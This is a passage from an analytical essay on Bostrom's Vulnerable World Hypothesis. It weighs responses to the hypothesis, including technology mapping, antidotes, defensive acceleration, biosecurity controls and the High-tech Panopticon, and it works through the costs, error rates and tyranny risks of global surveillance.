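For Type-2b, he imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction *X* of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that an *X* of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world, given how little most people donate to global charity. Suppose a great moral improvement doubled the gain needed to tempt that many people, from 1 to 2 per cent. This would prevent disaster only if the technology offered a gain between those two figures. A gain of 3 per cent would still lead to disaster. Bostrom admits that charity may be a poor guide, since people might give up more to avoid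 doing harm than to do good. A modest rise in benevolence might also make people more willing to support collective solutions.

### Mapping the urn

Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on controlling technology too soon because he treats invention as almost random. He proposes a "metatechnological map", like the technology trees in strategy games, that would show which inventions depend on which others and where the dangers lie, so that people could avoid inventing Bostrom's "black balls". He writes that repairing a car also looks exceedingly unpromising to someone who knows nothing about cars, yet a good mechanic does it routinely with a rough mental map of the parts. He thinks technologies can be mapped too, because engineers develop them step by step from existing ones. The work could draw on expert surveys, patent analysis and "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known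 physics permits before anyone can build it.

Ćirković grants that the task may look too complex, but replies that people have often wrongly called things impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for example, argued that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. Such mistakes are a reason not to dismiss the project, but they do not show that it would succeed. The map would have to identify dangers nobody has encountered, whereas mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb misjudged a device they were about to test, and forecasters would know far less about inventions decades away.

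A good map could also be dangerous, since an attacker could use a list of black balls and the steps leading to them. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by producing such information. Nielsen suspects that something similar has already happened with AI, where early warnings seem to have inspired several power-seeking people to start what became the leading companies. Even with a perfect map, everyone who could reach a black ball would have to leave it alone, so the world would still need some way to stop those who refused. The map would be most useful for deciding which research to slow down and which defenses to start early.

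### An antidote for every danger

Tabarrok draws nearly the opposite lesson from the urn. He argues that surveillance is only one of many possible remedies for a dangerous technology. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered immunity could each defeat a biological weapon. Against "easy nukes", people might build blast-resistant buildings or live very far apart. If every black ball has an antidote, he reasons, humanity should invent as widely and as fast as it can. Inventing widely makes it more likely that a danger and its antidote will arrive together, and inventing fast shortens the wait when the antidote comes later.

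A simple model supports part of this. Suppose that a black ball destroys civilization unless its antidote arrives earlier or in the same draw, and that an antidote works immediately.

| Contents of the urn | Balls per draw | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 danger, 1 antidote | 1 | 50% |
| 1 danger, 1 antidote, 8 harmless balls | 5 | 72% |
| 10 dangers, each with 1 antidote | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 dangers, each with 1 antidote | 10 | 5% |
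| 10 dangers, each with 9 antidotes | 1 | 35% |

In the second row, ruin requires the black ball to be among the first five (a chance of 5/10) and the antidote among the last five (5/9), a combined chance of 28 per cent. Drawing more balls at once therefore helps. But if there are ten dangers, each must be met in time, and the chance of survival with single draws is one half to the tenth power, or about 0.1 per cent. Drawing ten balls at once raises that chance about fiftyfold and still leaves ruin almost certain. Having several antidotes to each danger helps much more.

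A commenter on Tabarrok's essay objected that an antidote must be deployed as well as discovered. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while a pathogen may need only one release. Tabarrok replied by defining an antidote as a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger if both arrive at the same time. A virus that costs $5 per infection, for example, might call for a vaccine that costs $1 per dose. This definition answers the objection but makes it harder to believe that every danger has an antidote. Faster research also does not speed up manufacturing and distribution. If a defense takes two years to invent and two more to deploy, doubling the pace of research shortens the dangerous period from four years to three.

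Tabarrok is confident that antidotes exist, partly because white balls are so common. He estimates that humanity has drawn more than 500 million balls without a black one. But the number of white balls does not show that any of them counters a particular black one. Bostrom thinks destruction might keep the advantage even at "technological maturity", when humanity has nearly all the control over nature it could ever gain. Tabarrok assumes that a civilization that had discovered everything would be safe. Neither can prove his view, but Tabarrok needs an antidote for every danger, while a single danger without one could be enough to make the VWH true.

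### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed accelerating technology selectively. He called this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. It resembles differential technological development but adds the condition that protection must not depend on giving central authorities more power.

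In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that free societies thrive where defense is easy, and that the strongest tend to end up ruling where attack is easy. He rejects the wearable "freedom tag" of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon because central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. He also rejects a general slowdown, which he thinks would be very harmful and would reward whoever cheated most. He concedes that restraint can work for a time, as it has in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

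Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry testers that can detect the virus in one breath. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when infected, and the disease disappears within two months. The arithmetic is plausible, because if each case would normally infect three others, filtering might halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people then cut their transmission by two-thirds, the average falls to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. A defense can therefore stop an epidemic even if many people ignore it. Homemade nuclear weapons are a much harder case, because every unprotected city would remain a target.

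Critics of Buterin's 2023 essay argued that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, there may be no time to build the defenses first. Buterin found this criticism especially compelling. In response, he supports making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This could be done with industrial AI hardware that stops running unless three international bodies approve it every week. Even Buterin's decentralized program therefore includes a limited form of global governance for the danger he considers most urgent.

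Nielsen argues that markets supply too little safety because it is often a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. If an air filter costs $100 and provides $20 of protection to its owner and $200 to other people, it is worth installing, but a self-interested person would not buy it. Nielsen writes that both Bostrom and Buterin leave this problem unsolved. He suggests taxing technologies, perhaps including dangerous AI, for the harm they do to others. Such a tax is easier to set for pollution, which governments can measure, than for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

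### Partial protection in biology

Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, and his main example is biotechnology. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. They could also track key equipment, extend background checks, protect whistleblowers, license amateur biologists and require suppliers to verify their customers. Funders and ethics committees could ask whether a project would help a future terrorist. Bostrom would also promote outbreak monitoring, public health services and air filtration, which Buterin favors too.

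Such controls could matter a great deal if they kept the number of people able to release a deadly pathogen small, because the chance that somebody does so grows with that number. Tabarrok, who opposes Bostrom's larger program, also thinks moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could bring some easy gains.

The controls on dangerous pathogens that Bostrom described in 2019 had two important gaps. The United States had strengthened its checks on people who handle these pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001, but no system coordinated such rules worldwide, so a would-be attacker could look for a country with weaker ones. The rules also concentrated on samples of microorganisms, although information and equipment were increasingly more important. Countries could address information and equipment by updating their own rules, but worldwide coordination would require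 them to persuade or compel the least careful countries to cooperate.

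## Would surveillance and global governance remove the danger, and at what risk?

Measures such as background checks protect against particular dangers, but Bostrom thinks a general defense requires both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He argues that together they would stabilize most vulnerabilities, so humanity could safely keep inventing even if the Vulnerable World Hypothesis were true.

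| Vulnerability | Preventive policing could | Global governance could |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: easy destruction by a few | intercept attackers | compel reluctant states to police their citizens |
| Type-2a: powerful actors with reasons to attack | do little, and might make matters worse | ban the weapon and enforce the ban |
| Type-2b: small harms by very many | help in cases like the "runaway mob" | make every state do its part |
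| Type-0: unforeseen accident | do nothing directly | impose caution, if anyone suspected the danger |

Guarding against a pathogen that one person could release would require both surveillance and global governance. A state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Better policing at home could make wars between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. But better monitoring might also make arms treaties easier to verify.

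### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive policing with a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who refuse to stop a forbidden activity after repeated warnings may face arrest. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces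 and vehicles.

The system would have some safeguards. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until an investigation required them, while AI and human supervisors would watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests showing anonymized footage to 100 random citizens and alerting the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. But encryption would not keep messages private, because the "freedom tag" would film the screen. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name on purpose, to remind readers of all the ways people could use such a system.

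Bostrom writes that if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate of what the system would cost. Whether the total would be below 1 per cent depends on how GDP is measured. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it would have been about $1.08 trillion. This was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), but 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. World GDP at market rates has since passed $110 trillion, and monitoring eight billion people would now cost about 1 per cent of it. Bostrom thinks that at $140 per person the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes, which would cut spending on police, courts and prisons.

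Part of the technology already exists. In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom said that governments had long been able to record everyone's calls and posts but had needed a human analyst to study each person of interest. He thought that AI could now analyze what everybody says and writes, including their opinions of the government. The journalist James Ball writes in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the technology for industrial-scale observation is already in widespread use. He opens with an imagined scenario in which American agencies use commercial data to unmask anonymous social media accounts, while AI-run personas infiltrate protesters' group chats. Sorting messages is a different task from recognizing a weapon from someone's hand movements, so this kind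 of progress does more to expose dissidents than to stop a lone attacker who tells nobody.

### How reliable would it have to be?

Suppose 8,000 people, the number implied by Bostrom's guess of one in a million, each try once to use a weapon that could end civilization in a single attack. If the system misses each attacker independently with probability *m*, the chance that it stops them all is (1 − *m*)^8,000. To keep the chance of a successful attack to 10 per cent, the system must miss no more than about one attacker in 76,000.

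| Share of attackers stopped | Expected number who get through | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |

If 8,000 new attackers appeared every year, a police force that missed only one in 10,000 would still probably fail to stop them all. Even a 10 per cent annual risk of failure would grow to 65 per cent over a decade.

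Less destructive weapons make the task much easier. If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 successful attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Stopping 90 per cent of the 8,000 would keep the toll below that threshold, at 800 million deaths. Surveillance is therefore a more plausible remedy for "easy nukes" than for a pathogen that needs only one release, although the world would need it most against the pathogen.

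False alarms are the other problem. If the AI wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of eight billion people, it would flag eight million innocent people, about 1,000 for every real attacker. This might be manageable if a flag only prompted a second look. Even if the AI flagged that many people every day and each case took ten minutes, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could review them all. The citizen panels would be a greater burden, because 100 viewers per case would mean 800 million viewings a day.

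The same error rate would be intolerable if the system were used to jail people. Bostrom predicts that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. This system would jail ten times as many innocent people per plotter. He also mentions a milder scheme in which only people on a list of suspects wear tags, but it would work against the single-release pathogen only if the list left out no more than one attacker in 76,000.

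### A world authority or a dominant superpower

Bostrom argues that the solution to "safe first strike" becomes "trivial" with effective global governance. A global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors, as intrusive as necessary, to make sure nobody rebuilds them. Alternatively, it could keep its own arsenal in case a state cheats. It would not need to settle lesser disputes. In theory, a dominant superpower could do the same in an emergency. Bostrom adds that global governance need not use fully legitimate means, though people might want legitimacy for other reasons.

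A dominant superpower might suffice, but becoming dominant could be very dangerous. Rivals who saw a state nearing dominance would have a reason to attack before it got there, much as they would in the "safe first strike" scenario.

A world government might also lack the will to solve a problem that it has the power to solve. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok points out that most states spend billions subsidizing cars and fossil fuels, although they could tax the damage instead. He expects a world government to be even more vulnerable to lobbying, because it could spread the cost of each favor over billions more people. His argument is a good reason to doubt that it would deal with "worse global warming", where the harm is slow and the lobbies are strong. The argument is less convincing for nuclear war, which would threaten the rulers too.

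### Building it before the alarm

Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a particular danger appears, they may not have time to set up global governance or surveillance. They have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. A worldwide surveillance system would also take many years to build. Yet a laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how anyone might use it for mass destruction. The world might have only days or hours of warning, or even "negative" warning if nobody could explain the danger publicly without spreading it.

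Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system early and leaving most of its powers unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to activate those powers. He quotes Julian Sanchez's example of compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities activate only by warrant. The authorities might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would tempt any later government that acted from panic or malice.

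Whether standby is worth the risk depends on two unknown probabilities. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a danger too sudden to prepare for, and a 0.2 per cent chance that somebody seizes the standby system and turns it against the public. Over 50 years, the chance of the sudden danger is about 5 per cent and the chance of a takeover is about 10 per cent. Swapping the two figures would make standby look much better. Bostrom argues that if nobody builds a careful system in advance, a frightened government may build a worse one in a crisis. If so, refusing to build anything now does not eliminate the risk of tyranny.

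His main safeguard is "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a legitimate task. If five bodies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt in a decade, the chance of all five becoming corrupt would be 1 in 100,000. A coup that replaced all five at once would defeat this safeguard. Requiring consent from every body could also stop the system from operating in an emergency. If each body had a 1 per cent chance of not consenting in time, the system would stay off in about 5 per cent of emergencies, which is half of the total risk allowed in the pathogen example. Bostrom says only that there might be no fundamental barrier to such a design, not how likely it is to work. He adds that even an uncorrupted system might inspire copies without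 the same democratic safeguards.

### What watching everyone could do to society

The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that new and unpopular ideas form best in private, so surveillance harms even people who intend no harm. Bostrom largely concedes this. He writes that people who felt permanently on the record might become guarded and conventional, and that an intolerant majority could leave dissenters nowhere to hide. But he also expects monitoring to increase trust. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he compared a transparent world to a kibbutz or a small village, where a cheat cannot exploit one person and then move on to the next. The comparison is incomplete, because villagers can leave and can watch one another on roughly equal terms. The tag also records everything, while the VWH argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns.

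A single worldwide system could also be a single point of failure. Anyone who wanted to do enormous harm would have a reason to seek a job in its administration, and governments that trusted it might neglect vaccines and other defenses. They could fund both the system and those defenses, as Bostrom's support for partial measures implies. Capture by a tyrant is harder to guard against. In an interview with UnHerd, Bostrom counted a global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow as a form of existential risk. By that classification, it could be worse than the devastation the system is meant to prevent, which most people would survive. If permanent tyranny were ten times as bad as devastation, cutting the risk of devastation from 20 to 5 per cent would justify adding at most 1.5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny.

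### States as a source of devastation

History gives some reason to fear a world state more than a lone attacker. Tabarrok notes that states caused all the events closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's population. He argues that a world state determined to keep control would crush dissent, hold back any technology that threatened its position, and develop dangerous weapons and AI for its own use. If 15 per cent of the population resisted and the state killed them, the killings would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

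Tabarrok overstates how harsh the proposal is when he writes that any sign of dangerous research would bring armed police to imprison or kill the culprit. In Bostrom's vignette, officers first ask questions and give warnings. Tabarrok also admits that a world state would, at least nominally, prevent wars between states, and some of his examples come from such wars. His historical evidence shows what unchecked governments can do, but it comes from a world in which individuals could not destroy cities. It therefore cannot show whether governments or individuals would be the greater danger once individuals could.

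In a note, Bostrom discusses a related danger, that an AI police force and robot workers could make it easier for a ruler to kill much of the population. Today that would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy. He replies that these technologies would also weaken the motive, since a ruler with such a police force would already be secure, and an automated economy could give everyone a high standard of living at little cost. This reply applies to rulers who want only power or wealth, but not to one who hates part of the population.

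Repression could also create more attackers. Ćirković's Ye Wenjie effect is the idea that totalitarianism radicalizes many members of the apocalyptic residual. He extends it into a vicious circle in which surveillance makes society more totalitarian, repression radicalizes more people, and the larger residual makes the world more vulnerable. In the example of bombs that each kill a million people, a system that stops 90 per cent of 8,000 attackers lets 800 through. If resentment doubled the number of attackers, 1,600 would get through, which exceeds the threshold of 1,200. That is still far fewer than the 8,000 who would get through without surveillance, so the effect weakens the case for surveillance but doesn't reverse it. Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect, and he accepts that something like the Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky world.

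### Who speaks for humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the language of the debate as well as to the proposed measures. They draw on securitization theory, which holds that calling something a threat to survival can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. When the aim is to protect "humanity", somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and they fear that the result will be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They also distinguish a looming threat from a distant risk. An emergency response to a threat can end when the threat does, but a response to risk has no such end point because there is always another risk. This problem applies well to Bostrom's urn, since no one can ever be sure that it contains no more black balls.

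Hobson and Corry describe Bostrom as advocating extensive exceptional measures. Ćirković lists their article as an example of misunderstanding, because the measures Bostrom discusses become more totalitarian only in proportion to the danger. The correction is fair, but it does not answer their worry about who decides. Somebody would have to judge how great the danger was, and Bostrom's remark about a dominant superpower shows that one government could do so alone.

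### Could surveillance protect liberty?

Nielsen suspects there are other ways to escape the danger, but thinks it is worth asking whether surveillance could be compatible with a free society. He proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He uses "provable" to mean backed by very strong guarantees, using mathematical proof where possible and real-world safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI because proving one AI system safe does not stop a malicious group from building an unsafe one.

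Nielsen's optimism rests partly on how poorly people have designed surveillance so far. Most systems have had little outside oversight, have rarely divided the work among parties with different motives, and have faced no effective competition. There are therefore obvious improvements to try, though he has not yet offered a design. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. The companies' record is weak evidence that a system with powers of arrest would do as little harm, and Nielsen notes that Apple does not have life-and-death power over him.

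Surveillance need not mean filming everyone, however. In a 2026 passage quoted in nescio13's blog post *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (2026), Nielsen observes that societies prevent fires through materials, surveillance and institutions, not by making matches safe. A smoke detector watches for one danger and reveals almost nothing else about the people in the room. A similar detector for pathogens would be far less threatening than a freedom tag, but it would count as preventive policing only if it gave warning before a release.

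### Does Bostrom advocate the Panopticon?

Bostrom claims only that there is a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favor that others can outweigh. In his view, the likelier the hypothesis is to be true, the more weight this reason carries, in rough proportion. He does not judge whether the reasons in favor outweigh those against, and he warns readers not to take his brief treatment of the objections as a sign that they are weak. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that his gut sympathies were with "the punks" who defy the state, but that he did not know what would make the future go best.

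Critics answer that readers will remember the proposal without its qualifications. Bostrom published in a policy journal, and his opening list of policy implications includes the claim that a general defense against easily made weapons of mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He ends by telling anyone able to influence policing or global governance that fundamental changes in those areas "may be the only way" to achieve general protection. The 2021 *Aeon* essay closes with nearly the same advice. He also presented the idea to a TED audience. Futurism reported that he considered mass government surveillance necessary, although it also quoted him acknowledging "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

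The critics are right that this is more than a thought experiment, since Bostrom wants influential people to take the option seriously, but that falls short of recommending that they build it. In 2026 he told Gulan Media that more cooperation between major powers would probably be better, and gave a modest example. If Chinese investors owned shares in American AI companies and Americans owned shares in Chinese ones, he suggested, each country would gain something from the other's success and have less reason to race. In the same interview he named the use of AI to run totalitarian regimes as one of the dangers humanity will have to manage.
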